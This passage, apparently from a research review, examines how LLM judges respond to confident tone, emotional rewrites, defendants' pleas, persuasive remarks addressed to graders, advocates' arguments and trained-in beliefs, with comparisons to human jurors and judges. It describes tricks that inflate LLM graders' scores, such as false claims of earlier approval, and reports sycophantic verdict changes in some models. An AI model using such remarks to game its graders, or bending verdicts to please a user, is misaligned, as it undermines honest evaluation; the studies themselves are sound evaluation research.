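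The five models were small even by 2025 standards, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. All of them were sometimes fooled, often with high confidence. Most did best when both sides had 90 to 120 words. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that shorter answers gave too little detail to show which was right, while longer ones left more room for rhetoric. The models usually assigned a higher probability to their choice when they were right, which would help a user spot mistakes. But Phi-4, one of the two largest, was still fairly confident when it was wrong.

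The experiment cannot show how much of this was due to confidence, because the false argument was emotional as well as confident and no judge saw the same falsehood in a neutral tone. TruthfulQA's wrong answers are also common misconceptions, so the judge may have accepted them even without the argument. A comparison with a neutral defense of the false answer would show how many of the errors the rhetoric caused.

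### Confident witnesses

Jurors don't know whether a witness is right, and one of the few things they can observe directly is how confident the witness seems. A witness's confidence can be informative. Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989) cite an earlier study in which people tended to be more accurate when they were more confident, with an average within-person correlation of 0.48. They doubt this applies to eyewitnesses, who saw something complex and stressful and may feel they should know what happened because they were there.

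The correlation also describes changes within one person. A juror who hears a witness once can't tell whether "I'm positive" is unusual for that witness, and an LLM judge comparing two anonymous answers has the same difficulty.

Other people can also raise a witness's confidence. Wixted and Wells (2017) give the example of an officer who tells a hesitant witness that they clearly made the right choice. By the trial, the witness sincerely identifies the wrong person with high confidence, and the jury may convict for that reason alone. The witness's original hesitation would have been better evidence than the certainty the jury sees.

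Sounding more confident does not always make an expert witness more persuasive. In *Expert Witness Confidence and Juror Personality*, Cramer, Brodsky and DeCoster (2009) showed mock jurors one of three films in which an expert testified with a different level of confidence. The participants, 300 undergraduates according to Florida Tech's summary *Expert Witness & Credibility*, then chose a sentence and rated the expert's credibility. They found the expert most credible at the medium level of confidence, and those who rated the expert as more credible gave harsher sentences. PsychiatryOnline reported that the researchers advised speaking with a fair amount of certainty but not cockiness.

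The sentencing result is weaker evidence than the credibility result. The researchers controlled the expert's confidence, but not how credible each participant found the expert. Someone who already favored a harsh sentence may have rated a prosecution expert more highly. The rating scale also complicates the comparison. *The Impact of Expert Witness Knowledge on Perceived Credibility* (Cain and Smith, 2025) lists confidence as one of the scale's four parts, alongside knowledge, trustworthiness and likeability, so a more confident expert should score higher on that part almost by definition. If the most confident expert still scored lower overall, participants must have rated that expert lower on at least one of the other parts.

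The LLM judges in EMBER also penalized both doubt and emphatic certainty, which fits the view that models share human weaknesses. But the resemblance is loose, because the films varied posture and pace as well as words, and the participants rated a person instead of choosing between texts. Chen and colleagues found that confident wording on ChangeMyView helped persuade people but was not among the features that models favored.

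### When a confident source makes a mistake

Confidence can make a witness less credible once people learn that the witness has been wrong. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments on this. In one, according to a British Psychological Society summary, participants judged a confident and an unconfident witness to a car accident. They first found the confident witness more credible, but reversed that judgment after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day.

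In a study by Tenney and colleagues, two witnesses to an accident made the same mistake about an unrelated detail, but only one had been sure of it. The researchers conclude that people use such errors to infer how well calibrated a witness is.

A calculation shows why this is reasonable. Suppose half of all witnesses are well calibrated, and are wrong in 5% of their confident statements and 40% of their hesitant ones. The other half are wrong in 40% of their statements, however sure they sound. After one confident error, the chance that a witness is well calibrated falls from 50% to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.40), or about 11%. After one hesitant error, it stays at 50%. A juror who catches a confident error therefore has good reason to discount the witness's other confident statements.

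In two further experiments, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney had participants choose between opposing witnesses to a car accident. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained which witness participants believed. They relied on a witness's confidence when they knew nothing else about the witness, and stopped relying on it when they could see whether it was justified.

EMBER and the test by Zhou and colleagues cannot show whether LLM judges do the same, because they include no record of how often each answer's author has been right. A tester could adapt the car accident experiment by giving a judge two witness statements that differ only in confidence, recording which it believes, then revealing the same minor error in both. A judge that takes calibration into account should then shift towards the hesitant witness, whereas one that simply penalizes expressions of doubt should continue to favor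 the confident one.

Two findings give some reason to expect the second result. The judges that Cao and colleagues tested agreed little about which answers were well calibrated. The models that Pradhan and Goley tested often failed to discount statistics they could identify as impossible. A judge might similarly detect that a confident source had been wrong and still accept its claims.

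## Emotion, flattery and pity

Emotional tactics include writing an answer in an angry or cheerful tone, pleading with a jury, and flattering an examiner. A plea usually contains facts as well as feeling, but flattery contains no information about the work being marked. Whether emotion should count also depends on the decision. Remorse may justify a lighter sentence, but it is seldom a reason to think the defendant is innocent.

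### An emotional tone in the answer

Emotional tone swayed the typical judge more than any other cue that Lukassen and colleagues tested in October 2026. They used 150 math and science questions, each with two correct answers, one clear and one rambling. They told GPT-4-Turbo to rewrite every answer in four tones (cheerful, sad, angry and fearful) without changing its length, content or conclusion. Each judge then compared an emotional version of one answer with the original version of the other.

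One question is about the total cost of two cars. The angry version of the clear answer includes the line "Do I have to spell it out for you?" before the correct total of $160. The table shows how often each judge chose the better answer, with the four tones combined.

| Judge | No added tone | Tone on the better answer | Tone on the worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024 group) | 87% | 71% | 82% |
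| GPT-4o (2024 group) | 99% | 38% | 99% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 18% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 42% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98% | 38% | 99% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 30% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 27% | 99% |
| Median typed decision model | 99% | 42% | 100% |

When the better answer had an emotional tone, the median typed decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, so it usually chose the worse, rambling answer. The accuracy of the 2026 LLM judges fell to between 18% and 42%, compared with 38% for GPT-4o. The tone had the least effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was the least accurate judge to begin with. Giving the worse answer an emotional tone had very little effect.

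Unpleasant tones changed the most verdicts. The median LLM judge of 2026 kept 56% of its verdicts when the better answer was given a cheerful tone, but only 20 to 25% when the tone was angry, sad or fearful.

Some of these changes may be reasonable, especially those caused by anger. The instructions told the judges to consider helpfulness, and an answer that scolds the user is arguably less helpful than a civil one. But cheerfulness should do little harm to a math solution, and it still overturned 44% of the median judge's verdicts.

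The rewriting may also have removed the better answer's only advantage, its clarity. Both answers were correct, and exclamations or laments can make a calculation harder to follow. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that only rewrites as clear as the original could show how much of the effect is due to tone.

A few badly written rewrites cannot explain most of the changed verdicts. If they did, different judges would tend to change their verdicts on the same prompts, and to some extent this happened. When one LLM judge of 2026 changed its verdict, another did so on the same prompt 81% of the time, compared with 10% when the first did not. But these figures combine tones on the better answer, which changed most verdicts, with tones on the worse answer, which changed hardly any. Even if judges reacted to each rewrite independently, this mixture would produce rates of about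 70% and 17%. The cause is more likely something the rewrites had in common, possibly the emotion itself or a general loss of clarity.

Without human votes on these answers, it is unclear whether readers would also prefer a rambling answer to a clear but bad-tempered one.

### A defendant's plea

Wu studied pleas with JuryBench, the benchmark of simulated criminal trials. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 disputed cases with about 400 possible charges under US law. In one, a woman's partner dies from a single stab wound during a late-night argument. Her fingerprints are on the knife, but the partner had sent her threats. In her statement to the jury, she describes her fear for her child and apologizes for the death, but denies planning it.

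Every case has two possible defendants who face the same evidence, one who fits a common stereotype and one who contradicts it. In a statement of about 15 sentences, each defendant appeals for sympathy, justifies the act, expresses remorse or does some combination of these. A practicing lawyer checked the material, flagged 67 cases for rewriting, and rated each statement's emotional force and remorse from 1 to 5.

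Twenty models then played 12 jurors each, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. Each juror gave one verdict without the statement and one with it. Wu reports 432,000 decisions in total, although the full design would give 480,000. An expert rated the severity of every charge on a scale from 0 (not guilty) to 15, which allows a simple measure:

statement effect = severity without the statement − severity with it

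If a juror moves from a charge of severity 9 to one of severity 6, the effect is +3. A negative effect means the verdict became harsher. The table shows seven of the 20 models.

| Model | Average statement effect | More lenient | Harsher | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.55 | 15% | 5% | 80% |
| GPT-5 Mini | +0.33 | 14% | 9% | 77% |
| Grok-4.3 | +0.31 | 19% | 12% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.11 | 9% | 9% | 82% |
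| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.24 | 8% | 12% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.39 | 8% | 14% | 78% |
| Qwen3 | −0.59 | 11% | 19% | 70% |

Across the 20 models, between 68% and 86% of verdicts stayed the same after the defendant spoke. Fifteen models became harsher on average, but even the largest average changes were small on a 15-point scale. Individual verdicts could change much more, since switching between not guilty and a felony is a change of more than 5 points.

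The share of changed verdicts probably overstates the effect of the statements, because Wu did not subtract the changes that would occur if the model received the same prompt again. This problem affects the averages less, since chance should make about as many verdicts harsher as more lenient.

The statements contained information as well as emotion. In one case, a defendant charged with concealing a murder weapon explained that she wanted to protect her family from retaliation. A juror played by Gemini 3 Flash accepted this defense and changed its verdict to not guilty. The juror was responding to a new fact, which a human juror should also consider. In other cases, jurors cited inconsistencies between the statement and the evidence, or treated regret as an admission. A plea can therefore hurt a defendant by supplying evidence as well as by seeming insincere.

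To separate these influences, Wu fitted a regression for each model:

statement effect = α + β₁ z(emotional force) + β₂ z(remorse) + β₃ z

The function z puts the three ratings on a common scale. Background fit is the juror's ideology score times a score for how much the defendant's background should appeal to conservatives or liberals. Both scores run from −5 (conservative) to +5 (liberal). A defendant at −3 has a fit of +12 with a juror at −4 and −12 with a juror at +4.

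Background fit mattered more than emotion or remorse. A good fit made most models significantly more lenient and none significantly harsher. Emotional force made a modest majority of models more lenient but made others, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, harsher. Remorse made a sizable minority more lenient, had no clear effect on half, and made Grok and a few GPT models harsher.

The result for background is less surprising because each model's prompt included the statement "Your role background may affect your decision". The result may therefore show how models portray jurors more than what sways the models themselves.

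A second regression let the factors interact. Wu concludes that emotion or remorse alone can backfire, but that the two together earn leniency. The evidence for the combination is fairly good, since its coefficient was positive for 17 models and significantly so for eight. The evidence that emotion alone can backfire is weaker, because the coefficient for emotion applies to a statement with a remorse rating of zero, and the lowest possible rating was 1. The results show that emotion helped more when a statement also contained more remorse, but not that emotion without remorse would backfire.

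### People deciding the same cases

Wu also asked 12 Americans without legal training to decide 25 of the cases, first without the defendant's statement and then with it. The table compares their results with the models' results on the same cases.

| | People | Range across the 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| Average statement effect | −0.29 | −0.92 to +0.50 |
| More lenient | 13% | 4 to 18% |
| Harsher | 17% | 6 to 22% |
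| Unchanged | 70% | 62 to 89% |

The people also became slightly harsher on average. They changed their verdicts more often than 15 of the 20 models did, which counts against the view that LLM judges are easier to sway. When they became harsher, they most often said that remorse suggested guilt. Some also found the statement performative. When they became more lenient, they usually accepted the defendant's justification and sometimes also sympathized with the defendant's situation.

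In the regression for people, emotional force was associated with more lenient verdicts (a coefficient of +0.17) and remorse with harsher ones (−0.17). Both effects were statistically significant, but 12 people are too few to represent jurors in general. The participants also read the statement just after giving a verdict, and may have kept that verdict to appear consistent. The models instead received the two versions as separate prompts.

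The comparison cannot show whether people respond to a defendant's background as the models do, because nearly all the participants described themselves as politically moderate and, as Wu notes, they easily overlooked the background in a written survey. Earlier research with jurors suggests that people often treat a similar defendant more leniently, but sometimes judge a member of their own group more harshly for violating its values, which psychologists call the black sheep effect. No model showed a significant black sheep effect.

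In earlier studies of emotion in court that Wu cites, including a 2023 experiment on angry attorneys, emotion could help persuade a jury, but excessive rhetoric or a performative appeal could have the opposite effect. The models reacted in a similar way, but the summary of these studies gives only the direction of the human effects, so we can't tell from it whether humans or models react more strongly.

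### Sympathy for defendants and victims

In at least one experiment, professional judges reacted more strongly to a defendant's attitude than Wu's volunteers did. In the war-crimes appeal that Posner and Saran gave to GPT-4o, the sympathetic defendant was a Croat who had expressed deep regret and become vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission. The unsympathetic defendant was a Serb who had publicly ridiculed the tribunal and shown no remorse. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction when the precedent supported it. The figures for judges and students are GPT-4o's rates minus the reported differences.

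| Who decided | Remorseful defendant | Unrepentant defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | 40% | 100% |
| Law students | 91% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 96% |

The gap among the judges is large, but it is based on very few judges. The defendants also differed in nationality, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of remorse. Posner and Saran add that remorse may have some relevance, because a judge could take it as a sign that the defendant lacked criminal intent.

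A second experiment found no clear effect of sympathy. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a car-accident case that earlier researchers had given to 61 US federal judges. The question was whether to apply Kansas law, which capped the plaintiff's damages, or Nebraska law, which did not. The earlier researchers had made either the plaintiff or the driver more sympathetic by changing details such as whether the person was a paramedic or a drug dealer.

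GPT-5 ignored these details in all 200 runs. Posner and Saran conclude that the judges did not favor the sympathetic party either. However, their regression estimated that judges were about 21 percentage points more likely to apply the cap when the driver, who would benefit from it, was the sympathetic party. The 95% confidence interval runs from −9 to +52 points, so the result is compatible with no effect or a very large one and does not contradict the war-crimes experiment.

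The same case may contain another appeal to emotion, because every version described the plaintiff's injuries in gruesome detail. A court had valued her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000, but the cap would reduce this to $250,000. The human judges applied the cap in 31% of cases, although the law, as the experiment defined it, required it in 46%. GPT-5 applied the cap exactly when the law required it. GPT-4o, the older model, tended to avoid the cap, like the human judges.

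Posner and Saran suggest that the judges wanted to compensate a badly injured person in full. They distinguish this from sympathy, because a judge may believe even an unpleasant victim deserves full compensation. The injuries were the same in every version, so the experiment cannot show whether the description of them swayed the judges. Giving some judges a brief medical summary instead would test this.

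Being harmed can also improve how others see a person's character, which psychologists call the virtuous victim effect. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested it with a story about Lucia, a student who lends her iPad to a classmate. The classmate returns it in one version and breaks it in the other. Lucia behaves the same way in both, so her moral character should receive the same rating.

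Five models from 2025 rated Lucia between 0.5 and 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale when the classmate broke the iPad. Victims gained 0.5 points on average in the human experiment that Liu used as a benchmark, so four of the five models showed a larger effect than people. This evidence is weak because each model's score averages only about 10 answers, and no people rated this version of the story. A higher opinion of a victim also might not change a verdict.

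Liu also tested a more serious case, in which a man sexually assaults a woman at a party. In the human benchmark, people rated an assault victim 1.1 points higher than a woman who had not been assaulted, but only 0.2 points higher if she had first consented to intimacy and then wanted to stop. Liu found no such penalty for earlier consent in the models, but only two of them rated both kinds of victim, and those two gave both kinds the maximum score of 9, which may have hidden a small difference.

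### Remarks addressed to the grader

Remarks to a grader are the tactic that should least influence a verdict, because they add nothing to the work. *Can You Trick the Grader?* tested seven kinds of remark in solutions to math problems. Hwang and colleagues took up to 100 questions from each of five collections and all 40 from a sixth, drawn from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). For each question, GPT-4o wrote a solution containing deliberate errors in calculation, logic or notation.

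Fourteen LLM judges scored the solutions from 0 to 5 for correctness, clear reasoning, completeness and precision. They then scored the same solutions with a persuasive remark added. Each kind of remark had five versions, so that the results would not depend on a single wording.

The main results cover four judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 2.5 72B) on the six collections, for 24 combinations. Hwang and colleagues counted how often each technique raised the average score and calculated the mean increase in those cases. The table's last column averages all 24 results, including those where the score stayed the same or fell.

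| Technique | Content of the remark | Increases out of 24 | Mean change when the score rose | Mean change overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The judge has approved similar solutions before | 22 | +3.55% | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity | The writer has taken care and hopes for fair treatment in return | 23 | +2.34% | +2.2% |
| Identity | A logical model should agree with this solution | 20 | +2.33% | +1.8% |
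| Authority | A math expert has checked the solution | 18 | +2.49% | +1.5% |
| Flattery | The judge is expert enough to see the value of the reasoning | 16 | +1.21% | +0.4% |
| Majority | 93% of people agree with the solution | 11 | +1.41% | −0.7% |
| Pity | The writer did their best in difficult circumstances | 7 | +0.89% | −1.0% |

Appeals to consistency had the largest effect and appeals to pity the smallest, but all the increases were small. An increase of 3.55% raises a score of 3.5 by about 0.12 points. The judges' leniency was a bigger problem. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the wrong solutions average scores of 3.9 to 4.4 out of 5 even when the solutions contained no appeal.

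GPT-4o scored solutions 2.6 to 6.5% lower in all six collections when a remark claimed that 93% of people agreed with the solution. Pleas for pity lowered its scores in five of the six.

The wording of the remarks makes the techniques hard to compare. All five pleas for pity admit that the solution may have flaws, with phrases such as "may not be flawless". A judge could reasonably take this as a warning, so the low scores do not show that judges resist pity itself. The appeals to reciprocity instead describe the solution as clear, logical or well organized. These claims may partly explain why the appeals succeed, and the researchers did not test them separately.

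Appeals to consistency also bear on quality, since high marks for similar solutions would be some evidence that the new solution was good. The claim about earlier marks is false, but the judge has no record of its scores to check it against. The technique may therefore work because the judge wrongly accepts the writer's claim as evidence, rather than because it tries to appear consistent.

Flattery contains less information about the solution, and its overall effect was close to zero. Hwang and colleagues compared each remark with no remark at all, so adding any sentence could produce an effect this small. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that LLM judges favored sycophantic answers much more than people did, but those answers flattered the user rather than the judge.

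The other ten judges showed a few much larger changes. Llama 3.2 1B raised its scores by 53% after a claim that an expert had checked the solution, and Qwen 2.5 3B lowered its scores by 17% after a plea for pity. Both models are very small, and both results come from the AMC collection, which has only 40 questions.

Combining two techniques had a larger effect. With Qwen 2.5 14B, an appeal to consistency raised scores by an average of 2.4% across the six collections, and an appeal to identity raised them by 1.5%. Together they raised scores by 7.8%, about twice the sum of the separate effects, but that is only about a quarter of a point on a score of 3.5. None of the ten most effective pairs included pity.

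Hwang and colleagues also had Qwen 2.5 14B compare two solutions to each of 100 problems. Without added remarks, solution A won 36% of the comparisons, solution B won 41%, and 23% were ties. When an appeal to consistency accompanied solution A, its share rose to 42%, while solution B's hardly changed, at 40.5%, and ties fell to 17.5%. The remark therefore seems to have helped mainly by turning ties into wins, and rarely by reversing a clear preference.

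All 14 judges are now old, and the newest, GPT-4.1 mini, dates from April 2025. Of the seven techniques, claiming that a majority agrees has the closest counterpart in recent research. Lukassen and colleagues found that such a claim had little effect on the 2026 LLM judges, but they put the claim in the prompt, not in the answer. A current judge may respond differently when the answer's writer makes the claim.

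No human graders marked the solutions in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, so the suggestion that people have learned to discount persuasive remarks remains untested. To test it, teachers could mark the same wrong solutions with a persuasive remark, a neutral sentence or nothing added. Comparing the first two versions would show whether persuasion affects scores beyond the effect of adding any text. The teachers' scores would also show whether an increase of 0.1 points is unusual for a human grader.

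## Argument quality, prior beliefs and legal rules

Most of the experiments described so far add a cue to a finished answer, and a fair judge could ignore it. Arguments are harder to classify because a judge should respond to good ones, and most of them, like the emotional pleas in Wu's simulated trials, combine rhetoric with facts and reasons. A fair judge should neither decide beforehand nor always side with the more skilled advocate. To find out how much rhetoric contributes to a verdict, researchers have to separate it from the substance of the arguments, their order, and the view the judge would have taken without them.

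### Four advocates and 15 divided courts

Oisin Suttle and David Lillis tried to separate these influences in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. They wanted questions on which experts disagree, so they chose 15 appeals that had divided their judges. They took five each from the US federal courts of appeals, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court.

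GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates, each writing arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. In each trial, an LLM judge read a summary of the facts, the central legal question, and one argument for each side, written by two different advocates, then named the party that should win. Suttle and Lillis ran about 24,000 trials with 20 judge settings, grouped in ten pairs. The settings within each pair differed in how much the model reasoned before answering.

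Because each advocate argued for either side at random, a judge that decided purely on the case should let every advocate win about half the time. The researchers measured the departure from this:

p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of trials each of two advocates won against the other, and n is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, p₂ is 0.25, and if it wins all of them, p₂ is 0.5. A judge's population persuadability is the average of p₂ over all six pairs of advocates, weighted by the number of trials.

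Population persuadability ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, meaning the more successful advocate in a pair won 58 to 70% of the time on average. In each judge's most uneven pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the more successful advocate won 63 to 91% of trials.

Chance inflates the lowest averages, because the formula doesn't account for which advocate is ahead and so chance differences never cancel out. With about 100 trials for each pair, a judge that ignored the arguments would still score about 0.04. Even so, all 20 settings showed a statistically significant preference for some advocates over others.

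### Why a judge can seem hard to persuade

A judge can score low because it has its own view of the law or because it often cannot tell the arguments apart. Suppose a judge follows the better argument in 20% of trials and its own view of the case in the other 80%. The stronger advocate wins all of the trials decided on argument and half of the rest, or 60% in total. The stronger advocate also wins 60% if the judge follows the better argument in 20% of trials and otherwise picks whichever side comes first. Persuadability is 0.10 in both cases.

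Suttle and Lillis used two further tests to distinguish these cases. They repeated the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the order of the parties and their arguments reversed. They also had each judge decide the cases without any arguments, then gave it GPT-5.1's argument for the side it had rejected and no argument for the other side. The table shows seven of the 20 settings.

| Judge | Average win rate of the stronger advocate | Verdict changed when the order was reversed | Verdict changed after hearing only the other side |
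|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 60% | 18% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 61% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1, more reasoning | 61% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 69% | 16% | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 70% | 26% | 93% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 62% | 35% | 75% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 58% | 82% |

By the first measure, GPT-5 nano seems as hard to persuade as Claude Sonnet 4.5. But it changed its verdict in 58% of trials when the order was reversed, which is not statistically different from a coin toss. It was also persuaded by most one-sided arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely was, so its low score probably reflects its own leanings. It significantly favored one party in 13 of the 15 cases, whichever advocates appeared, while Qwen3-32B did so in only seven.

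Across the 20 settings, reversing the order changed between 11% and 58% of verdicts. Suttle and Lillis conclude that order has an effect beyond ordinary inconsistency, which they estimated from how often each judge gave its usual verdict on a case when it received no arguments. This baseline makes the judges look steadier than they are, because the reversal test compares two single verdicts, and either may differ from the judge's usual one.

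Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual verdict 92% of the time. If it is equally consistent when it reads arguments, two identical prompts would produce different verdicts in 8 to 15% of trials, so chance alone may explain why its verdict differed between orders in 11% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual verdict 97% of the time. By the same assumption, its verdicts would differ by chance in only 3 to 6% of trials. They differed between orders in 18%, which is good evidence that the order mattered.

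A consistent preference for one position explains only some of the reversals. Two settings significantly favored the party presented first, and five significantly favored the party presented second. Suttle and Lillis count Gemini as an eighth setting with a preference, but it chose the first party only 51% of the time. The other judges may favor the first argument in some cases and the second in others, or small changes to the prompt may reverse close decisions.

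The one-sided test shows why a judge should hear both parties. Qwen3-32B almost always accepted GPT-5.1's argument when nobody opposed it. Most of the smaller models did much the same, but the strongest models usually kept their original verdicts.

The result also depends on how the argument is presented. In another version of the test, the judge saw its own earlier verdict in the conversation, followed by a user's argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict 55% of the time instead of 11%. All four Claude settings changed their verdicts far more often in this version, while the GPT settings did so less often. Suttle and Lillis attribute the Claude result to sycophancy. When two parties disagree in the same prompt, there is no single user's opinion to agree with.

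### Legal content and presentation

An advocate may win because it finds a better legal point or because it presents the same point more convincingly. Suttle and Lillis tried to separate these explanations by giving the advocates a summary of the real parties' arguments. If weaker advocates lose because they miss important points, the summary should help them catch up.

Giving all the advocates the summary helped slightly. The judge distinguished less between them in 14 of the 20 settings, but none of these differences was significant. The researchers then had GPT-4o argue against itself, with only one side given the summary, and did the same with GPT-5.1. Four judges decided the trials.

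| Judge | Win rate of GPT-4o with the summary | Win rate of GPT-5.1 with the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56% | 52% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 68% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 51% |
| GPT-5.1 | 59% | 54% |

The better-informed side did better in all eight comparisons, although only GPT-4o's 68% was statistically significant on its own. Suttle and Lillis calculate that this result would be very unlikely by chance, but the comparisons use the same 15 cases, so they are not fully independent. GPT-4o, the weaker advocate, gained more, which fits the idea that it had been missing legal points.

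The remaining advantage may come from better reasoning rather than rhetoric. GPT-5.1 may apply the same points more closely to the facts or answer an obvious objection, and a judge should respond to that. The experiment therefore shows that content has some effect, but it cannot show how much of the remaining advantage comes from good reasoning and how much from persuasive style.

The number and type of arguments explain little of the LLM judges' choices. Gemini 3 Pro chose the side that made more arguments only 43 to 45% of the time, while the four Qwen settings chose it 55 to 59% of the time. Submissions that relied mainly on the text of the law did better than those that relied mainly on its purpose. But an advocate may appeal to purpose because the text is against them, so these submissions may do worse because their side has a weaker case. The argument labels are also uncertain, because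 Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned them and matched the reviewed human labels for a submission's main argument in only half of the 50 test items.

### How people rate the same arguments

Two law graduates also compared the advocates. They read 180 pairs of arguments and chose the one in each pair more likely to persuade a judge. Both arguments in a pair were for the same side of the same case. The graduates agreed on 100 pairs, or 56%, barely more than chance.

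Both graduates chose GPT-5.1's arguments most often, as the LLM judges did. But the LLM judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, while one graduate chose Gemini 3 Pro's arguments least often and the other chose Claude Sonnet 4.5's least often. Suttle and Lillis infer that the LLM judges respond to some features that the graduates did not consider important.

The two graduates agreed with each other so little that no set of choices could have matched them more than 78% of the time on average. Their task was also easier in one respect, because they never had to decide who should win the case. The study therefore cannot show whether lawyers would be more or less persuadable than the models. Experienced lawyers or judges would have to decide the same cases with the same pairs of opposing arguments to test that.

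A larger group of raters gives a steadier standard. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) used 631 debate speeches, each rated by 15 people from 1 to 5 for how well it opened the case for its side. Some speeches came from expert human debaters and others from automatic systems, including GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers gave the same speeches to 23 LLM judges.

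The larger models ranked the speeches much as people did. For five of the best judges, the average scores for each source of speeches correlated with the human averages at 0.85 to 0.92. But strong models gave lower scores than people did, especially to the artificial speeches. Qwen-2.5-72B gave human speeches about 4, like the human raters, but gave GPT-2's speeches about 1.5, almost two points below the human score.

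So LLM judges can recognize roughly the same differences in quality as people and still react to them more strongly. Sternlicht and colleagues add that averaging the ratings of 15 people smooths out extremes, which may account for part of the gap. But averaging cannot easily explain why the average human score was almost two points higher.

### Claims that a model was trained to accept

In the divided appeals, a judge's own view of the law could reasonably affect its verdict. Zahraei and colleagues instead asked models to rate how persuasive an argument was, whether or not they agreed with it. Their collection, ConvinceQA, contains 27,756 arguments for and against 1,263 claims. The claims include opinions, misinformation and harmful statements such as stereotypes.

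The simplest test uses a bare claim, that drinking bleach can cure COVID-19, and its negation. Neither includes a reason, so human raters scored both 1 out of 7 for persuasiveness. In the researchers' example, a model also gave the false claim 1, but gave the true one 6 and praised its reliance on evidence.

All 15 models favored claims their training had taught them to accept. For harmful claims, the average gap in score between a claim and its negation was 0.8 points for Qwen3-4B, 1.6 for GPT-4o mini and 2.5 for DeepSeek V3.2. The largest gap in any test was 3.4 points. The models noted the lack of evidence in 88% of the explanations that accompanied inflated scores.

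A true statement may be more persuasive because readers already have reasons to believe it. To rule out this explanation, the researchers invented a person, Dr. Soriel Anvik, about whom there were no facts. They trained a copy of a small model, OLMo-3 7B, on 1,002 documents praising him. Its rating for the bare statement that Anvik is honest rose from 1 to 6, and its rating for one strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. The ratings of another copy, trained on 836 critical documents, moved the other way.

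These are the most striking examples, and the average changes were smaller, at about 1 to 1.7 points. The training was also unusually intensive, with 40 passes through the favorable documents and 500 through the critical ones. Still, the experiment shows that a learned belief can change a judge's rating of an argument even when the belief has no basis in fact. A person who had read a thousand favorable documents might also find praise of Anvik believable, but the judge was told to rate the rhetoric alone and should not have counted believability as a quality of the argument.

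To find which stage of training produces this tendency, Zahraei and colleagues also compared versions of Tulu 3, an openly available model, saved after successive stages. The gap for misinformation was 2.4 points after training on example answers. It rose to 3.3 after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and was 3.1 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Preference training may therefore strengthen the tendency, though the stages differ in their data as well as their methods.

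The same beliefs also affected how models scored essays and debates. Gemma-2-9B scored well-written essays that argued for a harmful conclusion 3.4 points lower than matching essays with the opposite conclusion, while Llama-3.1-8B scored them only 0.2 points lower. In debates whose two speeches had the same structure, Gemma gave the side with the accepted view 2.2 more points, and OLMo gave it 0.4 more.

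Whether this does harm depends on the task. A teacher marking essay technique should not penalize the conclusion, but a judge that has to find the truth may be right to favor the true side of an evenly matched debate. A model whose beliefs help it resist persuasive falsehoods would also resist good arguments when those beliefs were wrong. People's own beliefs can affect their verdicts on debates too, but the human raters here, asked only about persuasiveness, treated the two bare claims alike. This supports the view that different things sway LLM judges and people, at least for the mostly small models in the test.

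### Precedent and sympathy

Legal rules give a judge another reason to set aside its own preferences. Posner and Saran tested this with the war-crimes appeal they gave to GPT-4o, varying both the law and the defendant. The appeal was based on the case of Momčilo Perišić, a former head of the Yugoslav army who had supplied another army that attacked civilians. The legal question was whether he had aided that army's crimes.

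The answer depended on whether the prosecution had to prove "specific direction", meaning that he had directed his support towards the crimes themselves. Half the participants received a real precedent in which the tribunal had held that this proof was unnecessary, which favored upholding the conviction. The others received a real precedent in which the tribunal had required this proof, which favored reversal. Neither precedent was binding, but a judge who follows the law closely would normally give such a precedent considerable weight.

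The defendant's attitude counted as sympathy. Whether he was remorseful or mocked the tribunal had no bearing on the question of specific direction.

The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction across both defendants. The figures follow from the differences and regression results that Posner and Saran report.

| Who decided | Precedent favored conviction | Precedent favored reversal |
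|---|---|---|
| 31 federal judges | 65% | 86% |
| Law students | 92% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 76% |

GPT-4o and the students upheld fewer convictions when the precedent favored reversal. The judges upheld more, though Posner and Saran suspect the small sample caused this odd result. Sympathy had a large effect on the judges but little on GPT-4o.

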